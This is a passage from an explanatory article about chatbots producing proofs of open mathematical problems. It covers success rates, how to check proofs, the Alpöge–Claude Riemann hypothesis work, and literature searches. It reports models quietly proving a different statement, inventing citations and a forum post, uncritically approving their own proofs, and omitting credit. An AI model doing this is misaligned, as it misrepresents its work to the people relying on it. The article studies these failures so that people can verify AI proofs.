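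First Proof prevents models from recalling the answer, but they can still adapt a published proof of something similar. The second problem in June, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Some of their solutions kept his labels for the parts of the figure, and none gave him proper credit.

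First Proof also differs from the runs over open problems because each answer already had a proof, of at most eight pages in June and twelve in October. The proof of an open problem may be hundreds of pages long, or the conjecture may be false. But the organisers made the June round harder by first trying questions on several public models and using ten that none of them had solved.

### Why the rates differ so much

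| Test (2026) | Tried | Solved | Rate | What counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Erdős problems, January | 700 | 13, of which 4 or 5 new | 2% (new: under 1%) | Human experts accepted the answer, including old solutions |
| DeepMind, Erdős statements, May | 353 | 9 | 3% | Lean proof, including parts and variants |
| DeepMind, integer sequences, May | 492 | 44 | 9% | Lean proof |
| First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June | 10 | 5 | 50% | Referees passed the written proof |
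| *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra, September | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean proof, one attempt of up to $300 |
| OpenAI release, October | About 4,000 | 372 groups | 9% | OpenAI published a result, including special cases |
| First Proof, GPT-6 Astra, October | 10 | 7 | 70% | Referees judged the written proof correct |

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao restates the claim that AI can do research as a template, in which some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research tasks with some success rate. Each row of the table fills in each "some" differently. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives two reasons not to treat 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both new proofs and old ones that the model found, and the 700 depend on labels from Bloom's site that nobody had checked one by one. OpenAI's 9 percent has a similar weakness, since the 372 groups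 include partial results and the company chose the 4,000 problems itself.

Tao has also cautioned that the Erdős problems vary in difficulty by orders of magnitude, and that many had received almost no attention. A model can score several percent on the list by solving only these, and its score is then a very poor predictor of its chances on a famous problem.

Even among the hard problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, success rates over repeated attempts varied so much that the average describes few of the individual problems. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved two others in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none.

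### From a success rate to a probability

Suppose a chatbot has produced a proof that looks right. How likely the proof is to be correct depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of attempts at such a problem that are correct, s the chance that a correct proof passes a given check, and f the chance that a wrong one passes it. The probability that a proof is correct, given that it passed the check, is then

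ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the share of attempts that are correct and pass, and the denominator is the share of all attempts that pass, correct or wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent of attempts are correct (p = 0.01), and that a check passes 95 percent of correct proofs (s = 0.95) and 10 percent of wrong ones (f = 0.10). Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and 95 of these pass. The other 9,900 are wrong, and 990 of these pass too. Only 95 of the 1,085 proofs that pass, or about 9 percent, are correct. The check catches nine out of ten wrong proofs, but most of the proofs that pass are still wrong because there were so many more wrong proofs to begin with.

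Each independent check that a claim passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by s/f, which is 9.5 here. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 9.5 to 99 after one check, and reach about 90 to 99 after two, which is a probability of about 48 percent.

For a famous conjecture, p is much smaller. If p = 0.0001, one attempt in 10,000 is correct and about 1,000 of the wrong ones pass the check, so a proof that passes has about a 0.1 percent chance of being right. A second independent check raises this only to about 0.9 percent. A single check strict enough to pass only one wrong proof in 100,000 would raise it to about 90 percent.

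DeepMind's figures for the 700 Erdős problems give a lower bound on f for a real verifier. Of the 200 marked answers that had passed Aletheia's verifier, 63 (31.5 percent) were technically correct and 6.5 percent answered the intended question. The verifier had therefore passed at least 137 flawed answers, out of at most 637 in total. That puts f, the share of flawed answers that pass, above 0.2, at least double the invented figure. Models have improved since December 2025, but few people have access to a verifier that a company has tuned for mathematics.

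### Why a second chat is not an independent check

A common way to check a chatbot's proof is to paste it into a new conversation and ask whether it is right. The rise from 9 to 48 percent assumes that the second check is as likely to catch a mistake the first one missed as any other mistake. Two chats with the same model don't meet this condition, because both rely on the same training. If the model cites a lemma that isn't in the literature, it may well accept that lemma when it checks the proof. Suppose the second check passes 70 percent of the wrong proofs that passed the first, which is another invented number. The probability that the proof is correct then rises from 9 percent to only about 12.

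In First Proof's June round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA harness that called it went wrong in nearly the same way on the third problem, which was about sums of random quantities. Both based their proofs on a comparison lemma and an estimate for the binomial distribution, which they attributed to papers that don't appear to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to the harness's comparison lemma.

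Checking a proof with another company's model may help less than it seems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI and human proofs cite. By this measure, proofs from different AI runs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled human proofs, and this held across models. But this comparison covers how models write proofs, and models may differ more in the errors they notice.

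Runs of the same model can also differ. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that GPT-6 Astra's four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments. It is therefore worth asking a fresh chat to check a proof, mostly for the objections it may raise. If it points to a particular line and explains what is wrong there, the user can check that objection without trusting the model, whereas its approval alone adds little.

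### What to look for before checking

Who made a claim, and with which model, should change your estimate of p before anyone has read the proof. A specialist who can explain the hardest step is more likely to be right than someone who only passes on the output, though an amateur's claim can be right, as Price's was. The model matters because some models have solved none of the problems that others solved. First Proof asks participants in its informal rounds for a complete transcript and a record of the computation they used. A claim that comes with both is easier to judge, because readers can see how much the person contributed and how many attempts came before it.

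A longer proof has more places to go wrong. If every page had a 1 percent chance of containing a fatal error, a ten-page proof would be sound about 90 percent of the time and a hundred-page proof about 37 percent. The best evidence that public models can write correct proofs comes from First Proof, whose questions have short proofs. A long, detailed proof is not necessarily a careful one. First Proof's referees repeatedly found that AI solutions treated routine steps meticulously and passed quickly over the most difficult steps, sometimes calling them "standard arguments". A short proof of a famous conjecture is also suspicious, because specialists have probably tried the short arguments. An explicit counterexample, like the Jacobian one, is an exception because it can be short and easy to check.

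An endorsement from a named expert who has read the whole proof is much stronger evidence than one from an unnamed group of mathematicians. The expert should work in the relevant field. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof about a randomly perturbed heat equation, but it had applied a theorem at every point when the theorem holds only at almost every point. The remaining points were the central difficulty of the problem, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

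A formal proof that compiles without `sorry` should raise belief the most, because it brings f close to zero for errors in the reasoning. However, the statement it proves may still differ from the question posed.

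## How to work on an open problem with a chatbot

People who have got new proofs from chatbots describe much the same procedure. They choose a problem, settle its exact wording, ask for a solution, ask for criticism of the answer in a separate conversation, and repeat. The evidence for each step comes mostly from users' descriptions and from developers who have automated the procedure, and controlled comparisons are rare.

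### Choosing a problem

According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős problems suit chatbots mainly because most of them are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory (the study of networks), where language models do better than in other areas. The way these fields work may partly explain this. Liu describes combinatorics as having many techniques but no central theme. By contrast, low-dimensional topology, the study of shapes such as knots and surfaces, relies on geometric arguments that are hard to write down rigorously, so a model trained on text probably has less to learn from.

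AI models can also solve some open problems in other fields. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that runs publicly available models through a fixed routine of planning, proving and checking. Seven experts supplied 18 research questions with no known answer, and the software solved 5 of them, in algebraic geometry, fluid equations, probability and inverse problems (working out a cause from its measured effects). Many of the unsolved questions were longstanding problems that specialists regard as very hard, so an overlooked question in geometry may be a better choice than a famous one about primes.

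It is better to pick a problem whose solution you could follow yourself, or to know someone who could, as Price did. A counterexample like the Jacobian one can be quick to test, but somebody has to read a long proof. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and that no human will read them.

Liu also gives rough guidance, as of November 2026, on which tool suits which problem. An ordinary chat answers small questions in minutes. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, which run programs on the user's computer, take 30 minutes to three hours on a problem the user expects to be solvable. Pharos suits complicated problems that need many lemmas, and it uses about a week's Pro subscription allowance every 12 hours.

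### Fixing the wording

A model can prove a slightly different statement without pointing out the change, as often happened in DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems. The easiest way to guard against this is to settle the wording of the problem before asking for a solution.

In an example from *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician uses a Google DeepMind research program to work on variants of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. The mathematician requests upper bounds on the area. The program replies with questions about which of the two open variants to study, and whether the aim is to prove that a known lower bound is the best possible or to find any new upper bound. It then drafts a list of goals, and starts the search only after the mathematician has corrected the wording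 and approved the list.

You can do the same in an ordinary chat by asking the model to restate the problem, define every symbol, and list any reading that would make the answer trivial. If you keep the agreed statement in a file, you can compare it with the theorem at the end of the proof.

If the statement might be false, Liu advises writing "prove or disprove". He did this with a conjecture that all the zeros of certain polynomials from combinatorics lie on the negative real axis. His prompt contained only the definition and that instruction. Rethlas, an open-source program that alternates between writing a proof and checking it, found a counterexample in just under five hours.

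### The first prompt

In December 2025, Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Barreto learned to present problems as easier than they were, which he calls "gaslighting" the model. Nobody has published a test of why this works. An and colleagues observed that models often drop a plan when they reach a difficult step, so this approach may work because a model persists longer with what looks like an ordinary exercise.

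Newer models may not need the trick. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model got a new result about the zeta function even though the prompt named a famous open problem. Barreto's method probably has a drawback too, because a model that assumes a proof exists may be more likely to write something that only resembles one. A reasonable compromise is to leave out the problem's history, ask the model to prove or disprove the statement, and tell it that a partial result with the gaps marked is acceptable.

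Liu recommends giving the chatbot the relevant papers, if possible as plain text or in LaTeX, the source format of most mathematical papers. You may have to get copyrighted books yourself. One Rethlas proof needed a theorem from such a book, but Rethlas requires the model to quote every outside result in full. To avoid reproducing the book's text, the model cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed.

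Published work can also keep a model from developing its own approach, so Rethlas blocks literature searches in every other round. A chat user can ask for one attempt without a web search and another with one.

For harder problems, An and colleagues have their software write a plan before the proof. Each step must be a precise claim, not an aim such as "show the function grows slowly". The plan also marks the newest and most difficult step, and ends with a critique of itself. If you ask for a plan like this, you find out where the difficulty lies before you read a long proof.

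### Criticism from a fresh chat

Price has a new chat check each answer, and repeats this until he has something that looks workable. An and colleagues found that a model checking a proof in the conversation that produced it tends to accept its own arguments. Checking in separate conversations with the same model helped, but still missed subtle flaws.

Rethlas writes the proof in one conversation that continues from round to round, so that partial results and failed attempts stay available. Its checker starts afresh each time and sees only the proof and the references. If you are working by hand, you can keep one long chat for the proof, open a new one for every check, and copy the specific objections back into the proof chat.

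The instructions you give the checker matter. Rethlas's checker returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps, and suggestions for repair, and it accepts a proof only when both lists are empty. An and colleagues noticed that a checker with too many things to look for misses important problems. QED therefore checks the statement and citations first, then the reasoning line by line.

Models are better at confirming an error than at finding one, according to research that Liu cites. OSVerify, a checking program that he helped to develop, has one agent propose possible errors and another judge each of them separately. A user can imitate this by asking one chat for the ten most doubtful steps in a proof, then asking a new chat about each step's validity. A user can also test a checker by planting a mistake in a proof known to be correct. If the checker approves the altered proof, its approval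 of a claimed solution is weak evidence that the solution is correct.

### Repeating, and when to stop

When a proof fails its check, QED's next step depends on what went wrong. If the plan is sound but the mistake is in carrying it out, QED rewrites the proof from the same plan. If the plan has a gap, it revises the plan. If the whole approach is wrong, it starts again. An and colleagues found that without this distinction, models switch between superficially different strategies and never stay with one long enough to get through its hard steps. It also helps to give each new attempt a list of what has failed and why.

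QED limits each kind of repetition, for example to three proofs from one plan and three fresh starts. A person needs a limit too, because repeated attempts may never succeed, as with most of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. If a model's success rate on a problem were one in three, it would fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time, and six times in a row about 9 percent. So after about six failures it makes more sense to try another model, add a new idea or change the problem than to run the same prompt again.

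The opposite mistake is to stop as soon as the checkers find no more errors. Liu and two colleagues obtained an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI models found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places. In another case, OSVerify found an error that broke a proof after three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex had found nothing.

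QED's own checker has a better record. Running on GPT-5.5, it accepted 17 of the 214 proofs that the same model had written, and experts agreed that all 17 were correct. But the sample is small. Even if one in ten of the proofs it accepts were wrong, there would be about a 17 percent chance of seeing no mistakes in 17.

### Guided work on the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge already had an idea of how a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might go when he worked on it with Claude. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, unlike other recent results, this one seems to have required its human guide's expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

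Alpöge says he started from a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials over a finite system of numbers take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians proved that version decades ago. One of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, shows that an equation has few solutions by building a function that is zero at every solution. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, where a zero of order m counts m times. If the function has a zero of order m at each of N solutions, then N × m is at most d, so N is at most d/m. For d = 1,000, zeros of order 1 give a limit of 1,000 solutions, while zeros of order 20 give a limit of 50.

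The method therefore needs zeros of high order, which mathematicians produce by making derivatives equal zero. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of order 2 at 3, because its derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians needed a substitute for them to apply the method to the primes.

Alpöge guided the search for that substitute. His timeline starts on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement. He had a new, simpler proof of the known version, and he had recognised Stepanov's method with zeros of order 1 in one of OpenAI's published results. He steered Claude towards a similar construction made from automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists use to study primes. One version of the construction behaved as if its zeros had order 2.

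Claude contributed more from that point on. Alpöge and Claude had begun to look at theta lifts, a standard way to carry an automorphic form from one symmetry group to another, and each extra lift raised the order. To study the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the prime powers up to a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion will astonish other mathematicians more than anything else in the argument. Claude also handled automorphic forms on larger groups, a subject Alpöge says he has not mastered.

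Alpöge is the only source for this division of credit. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary, which may not make sense. One specialist told Quanta Magazine, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own checks of the Lean code finished without errors the day after the announcement.

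Marcus (2026) concludes in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* that current AI could not have found the proof on its own. That may be right, but nobody has published a test that gives the same model the problem alone and the same computing time. Liu reports a similar comparison for Pharos's proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, which took 20 hours without hints and under 12 when an expert gave hints at the start.

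### Typical failures

An and colleagues list seven ways strong models go wrong on research problems. The table gives a warning sign and a remedy for each. Several of the remedies are manual versions of QED's automatic checks.

| Failure | How it shows in the text | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the problem | An extra assumption, a narrower range, a weaker conclusion, or "for some" in place of "for all" | Compare the final theorem with the saved statement word by word |
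| Invents or misstates a source | A theorem number, link or lemma that the cited paper does not contain | Ask for the full statement and its location, then open the source |
| Skips the hard step | "Clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" at the crucial point, next to pages of routine detail | Ask which step is new, and have it written out in full |
| Accepts its own proof, or agrees when pressed | A general verdict or an instant concession that points to no particular line | Use a fresh chat, and ask for specific objections |
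| Abandons its plan | A completely different method after one objection, with no reason why the old one failed | Ask whether the objection affects one step, the plan or the whole approach |
| Checks too much at once | A review with a brief remark on everything | Check the statement, the citations and the reasoning separately |
| Has blind spots | Repeated attempts that stall at the same point | Try another company's model |

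Without a dedicated citation check, a large share of the citations that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave in research-level proofs were wrong in some way. A proof that relies on a wrong citation can still be coherent throughout, so it is a good idea to look up every cited result the argument depends on.

A chatbot's proof can also give too much detail on easy steps. Alpöge says that the prose version of his proof opened with the observation that a number different from 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. He first put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the true length is about 60,000 pages.

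### Before announcing a result

Wouter van Doorn credits AI with most of the ideas in his recent papers, but he doesn't publish its proofs unchanged. He works through an idea until he understands it, then turns it into a version that he says is simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. Reworking an AI's output can also produce new mathematics. After Rethlas found its counterexample, Liu and a colleague turned the construction into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture, which the program had not connected with the first.

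The next step is to get a specialist to read the proof. After Anthropic's August run on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians then examined the work, and another employee produced a formal proof with Claude.

Formalising a result no longer takes a team of Lean experts. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who works partly on differential equations, describes how he does it in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), a guest post on Kevin Buzzard's blog. He began in February 2026, when the task was far from trivial and models wrote very poor code. Within a month, he and a co-author had formalised two of their joint papers in Lean. The models have improved a great deal since, and the post links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

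Taylor distinguishes autoformalisation, in which the model writes the Lean code with little human input, from semi-autoformalisation, in which a person guides the definitions and statements. He uses autoformalisation to check quickly that a theorem is correct. Semi-autoformalisation is safer for a result you plan to announce, because Lean will accept a valid proof even if the model has formalised a different theorem. You can have the model write only the formal statement first, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and compare it with your saved wording before letting the model continue.

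You need to be able to read Lean statements. Taylor found that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check that the statements in his papers were the right ones, although he had little programming experience and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. He started with the *Natural Number Game*, an online introduction to Lean. His training as a mathematician presumably helped, so a hobbyist may need more time or a second reader. Fields that Mathlib covers poorly also take more work. One of Taylor's colleagues had to build a separate library for their area, Banach lattices.

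Parts of a proof can be formalised before the whole proof is finished. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six largely independent parts, and Taylor formalises parts as checkpoints. He says this lets him take bigger risks in the rest of the paper.

When you announce the result, Liu advises naming the AI systems you used, saying which parts they generated, and taking responsibility for the correctness of the whole. If the model solved only a weak variant of a famous conjecture, he asks people not to advertise this as major progress on the conjecture itself.

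## Is the result new?

Finding out whether somebody has already proved a result can take longer than checking the proof. In Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems, the longest step was working out whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended questions. At one stage Feng and colleagues counted nine new solutions. They cut the number to five after searching further and asking outside experts, although the mathematics in the other four was correct. A formal proof doesn't help here, because Lean checks only that the proof is correct.

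### Four kinds of "solution"

When a model returns a correct solution to a problem listed as open, it may have repeated a proof from its training data, found a proof in an overlooked paper, combined known theorems for the first time, or produced a new idea.

Word-for-word recall is hard to notice because the answer looks like original work. In 2025 the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about networks on n points. A parity check is a chosen set of links, and a network passes it by containing an even number of them. The two asked how few checks are needed for every clique (a group of points all joined to one another) to fail at least one. For three points, one check containing all three possible links is enough, because a clique of two points has one of those links and the triangle has three.

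In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, two researchers report that GPT-5 first defended an answer of about n checks with faulty arguments and an invented forum post. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are needed. They then found, without the model, a construction that needs only that many. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, with exactly the proof GPT-5 gave. GPT-5 had not named him, although GPT-5 Pro found his paper in a later query.

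A record of a model's reasoning doesn't rule out that the model recalled the solution from its training data. DeepMind's agent, Aletheia, solved problem 1089, which two mathematicians had already answered in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that it was Erdős's question. The agent's log shows no sign that it opened this paper, but a sequel with an almost identical title appears in the log many times. Feng and colleagues call the risk of such recall "subconscious plagiarism".

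Retrieval is easier to check, because the model names its source. Problem 1043 is about the region of the complex plane where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. In 1958, Erdős and two co-authors asked whether this region always has a projection of length at most 2 onto some line. Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, giving a region whose projections are all longer than 2.386. His answer was in a brief remark between two theorems, which a published review of his paper overlooked, and most of the work was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the answer, then translated and explained the German proofs so that Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke could verify them.

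OpenAI's August 2026 proof that non-sofic groups exist is mainly a new combination of known theorems. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as you like. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a non-sofic group.

According to the Rényi Institute (2026), where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, the proof uses two earlier theorems. Kun had shown that finite networks imitating a certain rigid type of group can be split into well-connected pieces with small changes. He and Andreas Thom had shown that a good enough imitation on a single piece implies that certain other groups also have good finite approximations. Astra, OpenAI's model, supplied a way to match the pieces and extract one to which the second theorem applies.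 The proof then reaches a contradiction by using a group that lacks those approximations.

The best example of a new idea from a public chatbot is GPT-5.4 Pro's rule for building chains of divisors in problem 1196, a rule that specialists seem to have overlooked since 1935. Judging whether an idea is new takes readers who know the literature well. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture used tools that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. But the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the proof had not credited very similar ideas in the literature.

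Terence Tao's wiki of AI work on the Erdős problems gives some idea of how often older results turn up. *From Solvers to Research* (July 2026) reports that the wiki listed about 80 literature searches. In about 25 other entries, AI solved a problem with little human help and somebody later found a comparable published result. In nearly 40 more, the AI solution built on a comparable result that was already known.

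### Ten "previously unsolved" problems

In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced old results as new ones. This began after Sawhney searched for a solution to problem 339, which Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. Checking all the papers that cite it would have taken a person a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the existing solution on the first query, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

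Sawhney then contacted Sellke, who had recently taken leave from his academic post to work for OpenAI. For every problem marked open on Thomas Bloom's site, they gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. GPT-5's references were generally accurate, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. They found complete solutions to ten problems this way.

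Sellke's post on X correctly described these ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had been open for decades (eWeek, *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Bloom replied, "This is a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). He explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

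Weil deleted his post. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had made a similar claim, backtracked the next day, according to Marcus. The Decoder points out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had done but still used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean solving a problem or finding a paper that already solves it.

### Problem 333

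Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price made a more understandable mistake, with Problem 333. The problem concerns any set A of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to N falls to zero as N grows. It asks whether there is always a set B, with far fewer than √N members up to N, such that every number in A is the sum of two numbers in B.

Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted an AI-generated proof that the answer is no. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first time a language model had, entirely by itself, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman. Feng and colleagues say the correction came from their team, which knew about the paper because Aletheia had found it earlier that month.

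The 1977 theorem covers finite sets. Almost every set of about N^0.6 numbers up to N needs a B with at least √N/2 members. Such a set contains only a tiny share of the numbers up to N, so you can join these sets at larger and larger scales to get an infinite set that still thins out to zero but has no thin B. Erdős and Newman left out the details of the joining and called it a familiar process. They published this before Erdős posed the problem with Graham in 1980, so he may have overlooked his own answer.

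Barreto admitted the mistake and asked people on the site to search the literature more carefully. Quanta Magazine quotes him as saying that he had now "fallen for this twice" and found it gut-wrenching.

### The dispute over OpenAI's ten results

In its announcement of 1 August 2026, OpenAI originally said that its ten problems had all been open for at least ten years, and that nobody had made progress on the main question in that time. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, within days, specialists objected that two of the proofs relied on recent work.

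One of the two is about how tightly equal balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function satisfying certain conditions gives an upper limit on the density, so the task is to find a function that gives a low limit. OpenAI's paper applied the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function in terms of powers, and presented this as its first innovation. Miller (2026) replied in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that he and a collaborator had used the same step in a paper they posted in 2016, which OpenAI did not cite. That paper was the first result of a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform".

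Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, considers this plagiarism and evidence of misconduct. He also calls the result deeply impressive because it improves on a long-standing bound. He stopped looking for problems soon after the second page, so his evidence concerns one uncited step. He believes the 2016 paper was in the model's training data, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

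The second objection, about non-sofic groups, applies mostly to the announcement. OpenAI's manuscript names Kun's theorem and the Kun–Thom theorem as the two main inputs to that part of the proof. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, but he criticized the company's publicity for ignoring the 2016 and 2019 papers that had brought the problem within reach.

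OpenAI later changed the sentence about a decade without progress. A version of its announcement without that sentence still describes the problems as long-standing, but contains no claim about when people last made progress on them. The company also said it would make small updates to the paper, in line with normal academic practice. Miller had received no reply by 16 August.

Even a specialist can struggle to find the new part of an AI-written proof. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the paper on quantum games, another of the ten results, explains routine setup at length but introduces its crucial step without comment, deep in the text. If a model wrote your proof, it helps to search the literature for its crucial step as well as for the theorem.

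### How to search for an earlier solution

Mathematicians usually search the literature by following references or guessing a search phrase. They can instead give a chatbot with web search the full statement of the problem. The problem numbers on Bloom's site are useless for finding papers older than the site, because the numbers didn't exist yet.

The first step is to restate the problem in several equivalent forms. Erdős Problem 515 asks about integrals of |f|^(−λ), where f is a function of a complex number. Written as e^(−λ log |f|), the same expression makes the question a special case of a 1984 theorem about integrals of e^(−F). The 1984 paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, so a search for the original formula would probably miss it. The definitions also need to match. Since log |f| is infinite wherever f is zero, Sawhney and Sellke had to confirm that the theorem allows for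 this.

The next step is to look for the names that other fields or earlier decades gave to the same objects. For example, Problem 1089 is to find how many points are needed to guarantee n different distances between them. Papers from the early 1980s discuss "s-distance sets", which are sets of points with at most s different distances between them. You can ask a model for a list of such terms and their equivalents in German, French and Russian, then search for each.

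The next check is whether a stronger theorem implies the result. Part of problem 750 is about networks in which every group of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no links among them. GPT-5 found a 1982 theorem about networks in which nearly all of the m points can be split into two sets with no links inside either. The larger set must then have nearly m/2 points or more, a step that GPT-5 added and an ordinary web search would not have supplied.

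If the solution is an example or a formula, it helps to search for that too. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and the proof tool Aristotle produced a formula answering problem 397, which is about products of binomial coefficients. Liu notes that the problem had been question 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

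The next step is to give all these versions to a model with web search, in a new conversation that doesn't contain your proof. Sawhney and Sellke's prompt is a good example to follow, because it tells the model to look for a solution even though the problem is marked open. It helps to ask for the theorem number and exact wording of anything the model finds, and then to open the paper and check them yourself. A second search with another company's model takes little extra effort. It may also be worth asking a model in a separate chat to search for only the key steps of the proof, since the uncited idea in OpenAI's sphere-packing paper was a step in the argument.

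The last step is to write to mathematicians whose papers are closest to the result. They may know about unpublished work, or about a remark in a paper on another topic. A short message with the exact statement and a one-paragraph outline of the method is much easier to answer than a long proof. Feng and colleagues checked the literature before sending their solutions to outside experts, and the experts still found earlier work.

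### When the search finds nothing

After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to post on the Erdős site when a literature search found no solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call these reports a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the published literature. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search is. As a made-up example, suppose that half of the problems AI solves have an earlier solution somewhere, and that a careful search finds 80 percent of those solutions. Out of 100 problems, 50 have an earlier solution, and the search misses 10 of them. The search therefore finds nothing for 60 problems, of which 10, or about 17 percent, had already been solved.

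Some sources don't appear in any search engine. In January 2026 Neel Somani got a proof of Erdős problem 281 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Forum member KoishiChan then found that an older theorem settles the problem almost immediately. That theorem is apparently not available online, and very few papers cite it.

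People who try to keep an answer secret can still overlook a copy. First Proof's organisers had tried their questions on models to check for existing answers, but Scientific American reported that a partial proof for Martin Hairer's question turned up on an archived copy of his website.

Other earlier solutions may never have been published. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found many of the AI solutions with no known source, but did not consider them important enough to write up. KoishiChan's search found nothing for problem 728, but Sothanaphan likewise cautions that nobody can rule out an earlier proof. The honest way to announce such a result is to write "we found no earlier solution" and give the date and a list of what you searched.

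A chatbot's proof could also draw on users' private conversations. Thom says that he and a colleague had worked for months in ChatGPT on the matching problem that Astra's proof solves. He asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data or been accessible to the system, and Sellke replied that they had not. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom later called the answer dishonest because he thinks it covers only direct access. He does not claim to have proof that OpenAI used the chats.

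An old result can still be worth finding. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He later found that a 1976 paper with the vague title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it. Correcting a problem's label on Bloom's site saves other people from working on solved problems. A new proof of a known theorem can also be useful if the method works elsewhere. Tao described GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 281 as "rather different" from earlier ones.

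The same goes for results that rely heavily on earlier work. The online encyclopaedia MathWorld lists two papers on non-sofic groups from the weeks after OpenAI's announcement. One, by Kun and Thom, constructs new examples. The other, by Fournier-Facio, who had objected to the publicity, gives a non-sofic group that is torsion-free, meaning that repeating any operation other than the identity never gives the identity.

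## Does the proof answer the problem that was posed?

A proof can be new and correct but answer a different question from the one on the problem's page. In Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers did this. Lean doesn't catch the mismatch, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement in the file.

### Loosely worded problems

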